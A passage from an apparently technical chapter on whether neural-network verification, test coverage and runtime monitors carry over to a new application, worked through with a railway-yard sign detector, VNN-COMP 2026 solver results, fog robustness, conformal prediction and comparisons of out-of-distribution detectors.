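Many of the networks that solvers handle consist largely of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such neurons is enough to show the method:

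a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output y = a + b

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.5. The solver first calculates that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it ignores the fact that a and b are never large at the same time. The solver therefore splits the inputs at x = 0. When x is positive, b is zero, and when x is negative, a is zero, so y is at most 1 in both cases. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 1.

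Every neuron that can be either on or off within the input set may force the solver to split the problem again, so n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Solvers avoid nearly all of these cases by calculating tighter bounds, and many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small input set. The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the set as well as the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a leading solver had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 queries about an image classifier. It ran out of time on 6.6% of the queries, and on 14.3% for a wider version of the same network. For another pair of networks, trained to withstand larger changes to the image, the rate was 1.3% at both widths.

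### ACAS Xu: five inputs with physical meaning

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have used its networks to test solvers since 2017. Each network receives five numbers that describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "turn strongly left" or "clear of conflict", and the system follows the one with the lowest score. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights.

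An aviation engineer can write a requirement for such a network directly. For example, if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The words "close" and "straight ahead" become ranges of distance and angle, and every point in those ranges is a possible encounter. The standard set has ten properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

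The first solver took from seconds to days per query and never finished some of them. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

These counterexamples are useful because an engineer can draw each one as an encounter on paper and look up the intended advice. The designers of ACAS Xu first calculated that advice as a very large numerical table, then trained the networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the table at every entry and use the solver for encounters that fall between entries. Few networks have such a reference. Even for ACAS Xu, a proof shows only that the network meets the written properties, and a mistake in the table would pass into the network unnoticed.

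### What is missing for camera images

The corresponding requirement for the railway yard would be that the detector finds the stop board in every image that shows one within 80 metres. To check this, a solver needs constraints on pixel values that define which images show a stop board within that distance. Nobody can write such constraints for a stop board or a pedestrian. If someone could, they could use the constraints as the detector instead of a network.

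Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by attaching an image generator to the network. One set of queries in the competition concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. The generator turns these into a picture, and the controller responds to it. With so few inputs, the queries resemble those for ACAS Xu, and nine tools settled all 60. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. A firm that took this approach to another airport would need a new generator and evidence that its pictures resemble the images the camera there will capture.

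Text raises a similar difficulty. In another set of queries, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword the sentence in several ways and draw a box around the resulting points, and the solver checks whether a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. But most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the solver may find a counterexample that no user could type.

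### The reach of the tools in 2026

The competition had eight teams and 25 sets of queries in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition grew to 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on nine of these sets.

| Network | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
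|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 flight quantities | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 4 numbers | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 400–800 sensor readings | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 numbers per sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Indoor objects, with tiny camera movements | 5,376 pixel values | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | 8,112 pixel values | 72 | 66 | 0 |
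| Two small vision transformers | 3,072 pixel values | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,288 pixel values | 45 | 0 | 36 |

VGG-16 has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer prevents verification. But its queries concern small changes to single photographs, some of them to one pixel. Networks designed for verification can also be too weak for practical use. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the object detector has a much smaller core than the original YOLO. Paterson and colleagues judged in 2025 that formal methods did not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

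The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to the sign-detector firm, and it is discouraging because no tool proved any of the queries. The queries cover three images for each of three networks, with five sizes of permitted change. Ten of the 13 tools settled none of them. These networks are unusual because they store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power. A firm therefore can't assume that a tool that works well on one type of network will work on another.

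A "proved" verdict is also only as reliable as the solver. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times (its developer blames a late bug for part of this). ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer queries as proved, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody refuted ACT's results, but the designers of that query set had removed most queries with easily found counterexamples, so false proofs could go unnoticed. ACT made ten errors elsewhere in the competition.

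Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and made no errors. This is encouraging, but a clean record on some 3,600 queries does not prove that the solver is correct. The organisers hope that solvers will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a safety engineer could at least run two independently written solvers on the same query.

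### Local robustness and pixel distance

Most of the image queries in the table concern local robustness. The engineer starts with one image x and permits every pixel value to change by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x if:

label(x′) = label(x) for every image x′ in which each pixel value differs from that in x by at most ε

A common choice is ε = 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Grese and Pasareanu describe a variant called targeted robustness in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, which rules out only one particular wrong label. For example, an engineer could prove that small input changes never make a network that judges a driver's reaction time switch from "fast" to "slow". In the yard, the firm might rule out a change from "stop board" to "speed board" and tolerate the opposite error.

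Training a network to be more robust usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and a solver could prove local robustness at ε = 2/255 for 66.0% of all the photographs. A network of the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and a solver could prove robustness for 35.5%.

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Grese and Pasareanu suggest clustering images that share a label and verifying a larger region around the centre of each cluster. Such regions could also help a runtime monitor recognise familiar inputs. But even for a large region, the proof shows only that the label stays constant, not that the label is correct. If the network misclassifies a dirty board as a wagon, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake when the pixels change slightly.

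Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what matters for safety. When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel may darken by 30 steps, yet a driver can still read the sign easily. A small shift of the camera can change the pixels along an edge from nearly black to nearly white. Both changes can occur from one second to the next, but they lie far outside a neighbourhood of one or two steps. The neighbourhood contains mostly patterns of faint noise that a camera is unlikely to produce and that matter mainly if an attacker can alter the image.

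Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, ask that verified properties relate to the system's real context. For an autonomous car, they consider robustness to weather more meaningful than robustness to image contrast. Choosing such a property requires knowledge of the application, so a firm can't simply copy it from another project.

### DeepCert and the fog example

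DeepCert replaces arbitrary pixel changes with a model of a physical effect, whose strength depends on a single number, again called ε. Paterson and colleagues use it to check their stop-sign detector in fog. A simple fog model mixes every pixel with the colour of the fog:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

The parameter ε sets the amount of fog, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for fog alone. For each test image, the solver searches for the smallest ε that changes the label. It varies one number instead of millions, and the result is an amount of fog, which a driver or a meteorologist can discuss.

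In the example, the detector must keep a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed, false and badly placed detections. In an illustrative graph, the score falls as fog thickens and drops below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. If fog on the vehicle's routes normally stays below that level, the developers can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement. But the score is an average over many images, so the detector may fail on some of them at much lower levels of fog.

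The argument also needs a way to convert 0.5 into real fog. Fog removes a fixed share of the light with every metre, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the light remains. In the simple model, a sign at distance d in fog with visibility V therefore has:

ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

A sign 80 metres away reaches ε = 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. If visibility falls to 100 metres, ε for the same sign rises to 0.91, and it only falls to 0.5 once the locomotive is within 23 metres. The locomotive needs 80 metres to stop from 25 km/h. To stop within 23 metres, it could travel at no more than about 13 km/h, even if its brakes responded instantly. A seemingly generous limit of ε = 0.5 could therefore halve the permitted speed in the yard.

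The fog model may not suit the yard either. Fog is a fairly even grey by day, but at night floodlights make it glow brightly around the lamps and leave it dark elsewhere, so a single fog colour is wrong. The safety-argument template of Paterson and colleagues requires developers to justify that the property they verify represents the intent of the safety requirement in the operating environment. The firm would therefore have to rewrite that justification for the yard, and probably change the fog model first.

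### When the sensor changes

For a network like those in ACAS Xu, engineers can replace a sensor without discarding the proofs, because the new sensor still delivers a distance in the same units and the proofs hold for every distance in the verified range. If the new sensor is less accurate, they can widen that range by the measurement error and rerun the verification query, which often takes a few seconds.

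A new camera affects much more, because it may differ in resolution, colour response, exposure and noise, and every local proof concerns the neighbourhood of an image from the old camera. The firm has to collect test images with the new camera, choose ε again, match the fog model to the new images and rerun all the queries. If it also retrains or quantises the network, the old proofs no longer apply to the weights in use.

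In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues accept training images from a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution. This is a reasonable argument that the data are relevant, but it does not extend a proof about one camera's images to the other's.

Even moving the same camera to a new position is usually too great a change for formal verification to cover. The indoor-object queries in the competition allow the camera to turn by angles such as 0.00025 degrees or move by distances such as 0.00001 metres. The camera in the locomotive sits 1.7 metres higher than the one in the car, which is 170,000 times that distance.

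### Neuron coverage and its critics

Structural coverage measures, such as branch coverage for conventional software, are based on the assumption that faults are more likely to remain in the parts that tests have not exercised. For neural networks, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold.

The argument for neuron coverage was that it distinguishes between test sets when code coverage cannot. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Researchers soon added finer measures. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another adapts MC/DC, a strict criterion for aviation software, by checking whether a change in one neuron independently affects a neuron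 in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that calculates six such measures, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground.

The two-neuron network from the start of this section shows that tests can reach 100% on the basic coverage measure and still miss a violation. Together, the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 activate both neurons, so coverage is 100%. Both outputs are 0.5, well below a limit of 0.9, but the network exceeds that limit at x = 1. A solver would find this violation immediately.

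In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage expose more defects. They started with attack algorithms, which alter images until a network makes a mistake, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Among the resulting test sets, those with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. Their images also looked less natural, and the network's answers were concentrated on fewer labels.

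Other experiments had similar results. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated tests with a coverage-driven tool and used them to retrain networks. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but network quality did not rise with it, and the tool was less effective than an ordinary attack algorithm. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage tools had earlier succeeded in finding faults because they searched for harmful changes to images, and that the high coverage itself probably contributed little.

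These results are strong evidence against generating tests to raise coverage. They are weaker evidence against treating low coverage as a warning, since a test set that leaves half the neurons inactive may well lack some kind of input. The experiments also rely heavily on artificially altered images, and the faults that occur in use may be different.

Proponents of coverage measures have mostly replied to criticism with new measures. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focus on the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions, and report that their measure helps assess whether a test set is diverse in meaning. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues from the analogy with program branches. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) continue the dispute in *Revisiting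 "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, which critically reviews a more recent measure that works on whole layers.

Even a better coverage measure would be hard to transfer between applications. The same 10,000 digit images covered 57.7% of one network and 83.6% of another, so an 80% requirement would reject the test set for the first and accept it for the second. The measures depend on a network's internal structure, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) warns that this makes them burdensome for teams that retrain often. It recommends combining them with measures that do not depend on the network, which a firm could keep using after retraining.

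### Tool, property and result

A firm that moves a network can ask separately whether it may keep the tool, the property it checked and the result.

| Technique | Tool | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification over physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu | transfers if it supports the network's layers | transfers if the quantities and the rules of the task stay the same | transfers within the proven ranges, for the same weights and arithmetic |
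| Local robustness | transfers on the same condition | the formula transfers, but the firm must justify ε and the choice of labels again | does not transfer to new images |
| DeepCert | transfers on the same condition | transfers if the model of the effect fits the new light and camera; the acceptable ε must be worked out again | does not transfer to new images |
| Neuron coverage | transfers | the definition transfers, but a required percentage does not | describes only the old tests on the old weights |

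Many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but processors round numbers, so a property proved by a very small margin can fail on the hardware.

A recent change to the standard query format may reduce the work needed after small alterations to a network. Since 2026 a query can refer to several networks, so an engineer could ask whether a quantised detector ever differs from the original by more than a given amount. Suppose the original proof shows that "stop board" leads every other label by at least 0.05 throughout some set of inputs. If a solver proves that quantisation changes no score by more than 0.02 on that set, "stop board" still leads by at least 0.01, so the original conclusion also holds for the quantised network.

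## Runtime monitors and uncertainty estimates in a new application

Proofs and test results cover inputs that engineers described or collected in advance. A runtime monitor runs on each input as it arrives, so it can compensate for behaviour that nobody predicted, provided the monitor still works in the new setting.

Suppose the detector misses 5% of boards, and a monitor catches four out of five of these misses by raising an alarm that stops the locomotive. Then only 1% of boards go unnoticed. If fog and the higher camera raise the detector's miss rate to 11.8%, as in the earlier example, and the monitor still catches four out of five misses, 2.4% of boards go unnoticed. This is less than the 5% the detector missed on the road without a monitor. If the monitor catches only half of the misses in the yard, 5.9% of boards go unnoticed.

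An alarm is also useless unless the system has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. The locomotive needs 80 metres to stop, so an alarm at 40 metres comes too late. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different safe response.

### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor rejects an output when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. A classifier gives every label a score, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

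probability of a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

With two labels, scores of 2.10 and 2.07 give probabilities of 51% and 49%, so almost any confidence threshold would reject the output. Scores of 6.0 and 1.0 give the higher-scoring label 99.3%, but so do scores of 1.0 and −4.0, because only the difference between scores affects the result. An image that matches no label well can therefore still get a very confident answer. Object detection has a further problem because a board the detector misses gets no label, and so has no confidence to check.

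An out-of-distribution detector compares the input with the training data instead. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those of the closest training images. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance from those features to the average of each class, scaled by how much the class varies. Either method can flag an unusual scene that the network labels with high confidence. However, an unusual input does not always lead to a wrong answer. The detector may flag every foggy image, including those that the network reads correctly, and miss a clear, familiar-looking board that the network misreads.

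Engineers can also check the output against other sensors or against what is physically plausible. The firm could compare the detector's output with a map of the yard's boards or with readings from a laser scanner. It could also use the locomotive's speed. At 25 km/h and 10 frames a second, the locomotive moves about 0.7 metres between frames, so if the detector places a board 60 metres away in one frame and 40 metres away in the next, at least one position is wrong.

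A plausibility check like this carries over fairly easily, because it depends on speeds and frame rates that the firm knows, and not on training images. It catches only errors that produce a contradiction, though. A stop board that the detector reads as a speed board, at the right distance, passes the test. Sensors can also fail together, since thick fog weakens a laser beam as well as a camera image. (Engineers can derive further monitors from the assumptions in a safety case, such as that the camera lens is clean.)

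### Why a threshold does not carry over

A hypothetical monitor catches 95% of bad inputs (those the network gets wrong) and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. The table shows how it would handle 100,000 inputs at two sites.

| | 1 input in 1,000 is bad | 1 input in 10 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 2% | about 68% |
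| Bad inputs without an alarm | 5 | 500 |

The monitor and its threshold are the same at both sites. Where bad inputs are rare, 98% of alarms are false, and staff will probably learn to ignore them. A camera taking 10 frames a second would trigger a false alarm every two seconds on average. Alarms look much more trustworthy at the site where bad inputs are common, but 100 times as many bad inputs get past the monitor. A firm that judged the monitor by how often its alarms were right would therefore rate it higher at the more dangerous site.

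The best threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A false alarm is less dangerous in the yard than on the road, so the firm could set a more sensitive threshold for the yard.

The example keeps the rates of 95% and 5% fixed, but they often change in a new application. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) set a threshold on small held-out photographs so that at most 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The limit held on new photographs of the same kind but began to fail on corrupted images.

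A firm can restore the false-alarm rate without labels if nearly all inputs at the new site are good. It collects ordinary images from the yard and sets the threshold so that 5% of them trigger an alarm. To measure how many bad inputs the monitor now catches, the firm needs bad inputs from the yard.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. In the usual version, the firm holds back n labelled images, called calibration images, and proceeds as follows:

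1. Give each calibration image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its correct label.
2. Choose a permitted error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For each new image, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives "stop board" 96%, the set contains only that label. If it gives "stop board" 55% and "speed board" 35%, the set contains both. The locomotive could stop whenever "stop board" is in the set and call for help when the set is empty or contains several labels.

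The coverage guarantee is:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α

The reason is that the new image also has a score, although nobody can compute it without the correct label. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument assumes nothing about the quality of the network, although a poor network produces larger sets.

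The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning every order of the 100 images is equally likely. Independent images from one site satisfy this, but calibration images from the road and a new image from the yard do not. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 94% of clear images and 54% of foggy ones. On a road where 10% of images are foggy, coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, the guaranteed level. In a yard where 40% are foggy, it falls to 78%.

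Weighted conformal prediction corrects for such a change using the importance weights from the section on test results. Each calibration image counts in proportion to its weight, as does the new image. The new image's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The cut-off q is the lowest score for which the calibration images scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, where the total includes the new image's weight.

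If 10 of the 99 calibration images are foggy, a new foggy image from the yard has a weight of about 4 and holds just under 4% of the total, so the method can find a cut-off. If only one is foggy, the new image has a weight of about 40 and holds 29% of the total. The calibration images then cannot reach 90%, so the method returns every possible label. This result is useful as a warning, which the reweighted error rate did not provide when the old data lacked fog.

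The guarantee fails in the same circumstances as importance weighting, for instance if the estimated weights are wrong or a board changes its meaning.

Good coverage at the old site is also poor evidence that a network will perform well at a new one. The theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues about pairs of models with identical outputs applies to conformal coverage as well as accuracy. It limits only what engineers can certify before the inputs change, so it does not apply to a monitor that observes the new inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues' own monitor, which needs no labels, cut errors by 28% when they used it to decide which answers to withhold. Whether such a reduction is worthwhile depends on how many correct answers the monitor also withholds.

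### Linking uncertainty to the operational design domain

A monitor can also use measurements of the surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes such a method for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off area to a parking space. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to conditions that sensors can measure, including fog, rain, light and speed. It then adds each condition to the operational design domain (ODD) with numerical boundaries.

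They then build a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which combines these conditions with evidence about the training data, the object detector's robustness and the adequacy of the tests. During operation, the car feeds its current readings into the network and gets an estimate of how likely the detector is to work correctly, along with the estimate's variance. Confidence in the detector can therefore fall as fog thickens, even if its softmax probabilities stay high.

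The firm could follow the same steps for its locomotive, but it would have to redo the hazard analysis and the boundaries. One of the five fog classes in the parking example covers visibilities from 244 to 805 metres. In the DeepCert example, the detector reached its fog limit for a sign 80 metres away at a visibility of about 350 metres. A monitor that identified only the fog class could not determine whether the locomotive was within that limit.

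Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation runs to refine the boundaries automatically, but the rules they print contradict each other. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather, with dim headlights, visibility of 1,000 metres and a sun angle above their threshold, is outside the ODD under one rule and inside it under another. Engineers would need to check such rules by hand before relying on them anywhere. The method also cannot detect conditions that no sensor measures, such as brake dust on a board.

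### Running monitors on other people's data

Some published monitors fail to run at all on new kinds of data. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tested three tools that examine the inside of a trained network and predict whether its answer is wrong:

- SelfChecker estimates which label each layer of the network points to, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers disagree with the final answer.
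- DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the output to conditions on each input value, then counts how many of these a new input violates.
- Prophecy learns rules about neuron values that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Two of the study's four authors had helped to develop it.

The researchers used 29 small networks for tabular data on bank customers, credit, house prices and diabetes, and one network for CIFAR-10 photographs. They first repeated the original experiments. SelfChecker's results were almost the same as its developers had reported. It caught 64% of the image network's errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the network's correct answers. DeepInfer's results matched the reported ones for house prices and diabetes but not for bank customers or credit, partly because its scripts contained fixed values and differed from one model to another.

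The researchers then swapped the data, but DeepInfer could not process images, and SelfChecker stopped with a numerical error on tables. Only Prophecy ran on both without changes. The researchers modified the other two until they ran, then compared all three by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On the tables, the reported averages were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On the photographs, they were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.06 respectively, although Prophecy reached 0.50 when it learned from a more balanced set of correct and wrong answers.

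These comparisons can't be right as printed. The first bank network gave 202 wrong answers in 1,058 cases, but the results list 597 correctly flagged errors for DeepInfer and 538 for SelfChecker. For all 30 networks, DeepInfer's counts match the actual number of errors only if its correct and false alarms were swapped. Reversing the swap lowers DeepInfer's coefficient from 0.59 to 0.04 on that bank network, and from 0.63 to 0.22 on the photographs. The ranking of the tools depends on these counts, but the finding that two of the three would not run on unfamiliar data does not.

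### Which detectors led on which data

Larger comparisons show that even monitors that run in every application do not keep the same rank across them. In experiments called FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. They scored each method by the error rate among the answers it accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. This score accounts for methods that alter the network, which might otherwise look good merely because they made the network worse and its errors easier to spot.

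The table gives this average error rate for a vision transformer with two monitors, plain softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance. Lower is better.

| Change in the inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Photographs of similar but unknown objects | 23.8% | 21.9% |
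| Photographs given to a network that reads house numbers | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on objects that the network had no label for, but clearly worse on familiar objects that looked different. Fog and dirt in the yard are changes of the second kind. No published method in the study beat the softmax baselines over the full range of changes.

But there were two baselines, which makes them harder to beat. One is the plain confidence in the table. The other averages the softmax probabilities over 50 runs, each with some neurons randomly switched off. With the vision transformer, the averaged version had the lower error rate on tissue from the original hospitals, so a firm choosing between the two on those results would have picked it. At the new hospital, its error rate was 30.4%, compared with 6.3% for the plain version. Most of this difference probably comes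 from the network itself. Jaeger and colleagues had trained it differently for the averaged version, and it was right for only 60.5% of the new images instead of 83.4%.

Softmax confidence also depends on the hardware, so moving a network to a processor with lower numerical precision could make a monitor much less effective without changing any predicted labels. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that the processor rounds many of them to exactly 1, and the monitor can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.86 in 32-bit and 0.69 in 16-bit.

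*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on a narrower task, recognising images of objects that the network has no label for. It calls these images "near" if they are hard to tell from familiar ones and "far" if they are easy. The table shows the AUROC of four methods that need no retraining. ASH discards most of the activity in a late layer before calculating a score.

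| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

Among the methods that need no retraining, ASH was the best on ImageNet but one of the weaker ones on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours did best on near images in CIFAR-10 but worse than softmax confidence on near images in ImageNet. Softmax confidence, the simple baseline, was always close to the best result on near images but scored more than ten points below ASH on far ones. The near results are more relevant to the yard because an unfamiliar shunting board resembles a road sign. Zhang and colleagues also found that all methods perform poorly when they must accept familiar objects in altered images and still reject unknown ones, a task closer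 to what a locomotive needs.

Careless measurement probably does not explain the disagreement between data sets. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) repeated six of these methods on the same ImageNet network, and four of the near scores matched the published ones to within 0.02 percentage points. Far scores were typically 0.1 to 1.3 points lower, apparently because the far images differed. The way researchers tune the detectors does not seem to be the main cause either. OpenOOD tunes them with sample images of unknown objects, which a firm may not have for its new site, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports generally comparable results from tuning with familiar images alone.

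De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer most directly, in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*. They applied seven detectors to 17 data sets, using vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible labels. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones also passed. Every detector let through at least 89% of the unfamiliar images on at least one data set. In a smaller comparison, replacing only the vision-language model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 cases.

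They attribute the reversals to the information each detector discards. Softmax-based detectors keep sharpness, the gap between the best label and the rest, but lose the level, which is how well the image matches the best label in absolute terms. On photographs of bird species, the level separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. A detector that used it let through 2% of unfamiliar images, while a softmax-based one let through 23%. On ImageNet, sharpness separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the level did.

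A detector that also compares the image with a large vocabulary of unrelated words missed a smaller share of unfamiliar images than the softmax-based one on ImageNet (by 13 percentage points), but a larger share on handwritten digits (by 38 points). The choice of monitor also depends on the number of labels, so a firm that adds new board types to its detector may need a different monitor.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper that rejects an image if the original detector's score, the level or the sharpness is unusually low compared with those of familiar images. With a softmax-based detector, the wrapper reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed from 42.6% to 30.5% on average. They advise retesting the monitor whenever the application or the underlying model changes.

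For the yard, that test requires bad inputs. As with boards, a 5% limit requires at least 59 of them. If 1 input in 1,000 is bad, the firm will have to collect and label about 59,000 inputs to find that many.

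## How practitioners choose methods for a particular application

Most projects don't have the budget to try every available monitor, training method and test on local data, so engineers have to narrow the choice first. An obvious shortcut is to pick the method that scores best on a public benchmark.

### Choosing the benchmark leader

Training methods offer a good test of this shortcut because researchers have compared many of them under equal conditions. Some use labelled images from several sources, such as hospitals, to try to train a network that also works on images from a source it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with plain training, which pools all the images and minimises the average error.

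"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared methods on seven collections of images, each divided by source. It held out one source at a time, trained networks on the others, and measured their accuracy on the held-out source. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and CORAL, the best of the eight alternatives, averaged 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average under any of them. Their plain training also beat the best earlier results on four collections, for instance by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images, and careful tuning explain this improvement.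 A method that appears to beat plain training may therefore only have been compared with a weak baseline.

Their results can also test the shortcut directly. The table omits the two of the seven collections that contain altered handwritten digits. For each of the other five, it shows the leading method, its gain over plain training on that collection, and its average gain on the other four. The gains are in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

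| Collection | Leading method | Gain where it led | Average gain on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | DANN | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| PACS | CORAL | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Office-Home | Mixup | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | MMD | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| DomainNet | CORAL and MLDG (tied) | +0.6 | +0.2 (CORAL), −0.4 (MLDG) |

An engineer who picked the top method on one collection would usually have done worse with it on the others than with plain training. Of the nine methods, DANN ranked first on VLCS but last on Office-Home, and MMD ranked first on Terra Incognita but last on VLCS. Chance explains part of this, because the top method in any comparison tends to be lucky as well as good. MMD's score on Terra Incognita has a standard error of 1.4 points, so much of its 2.1-point lead could be luck.

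A method's advantage can also depend on how the researchers chose its settings. IRM, another of the eight methods, tries to learn features that relate to the label in the same way at every source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested it on Colored MNIST, a collection in which some features' relation to the label changes between sources. When they chose settings using labelled images from the hidden source, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and plain training reached 58.5%. When they used only images from the training sources, IRM reached 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. A firm without labels from its new site could not have relied on getting any of the 11.7-point gain.

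Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. They point out that each method assumes something different about what stays the same between sources, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. They add that, in practice, the easiest way to build a cartoon classifier would be to collect and label a few cartoons.

### Matching the method to the shift

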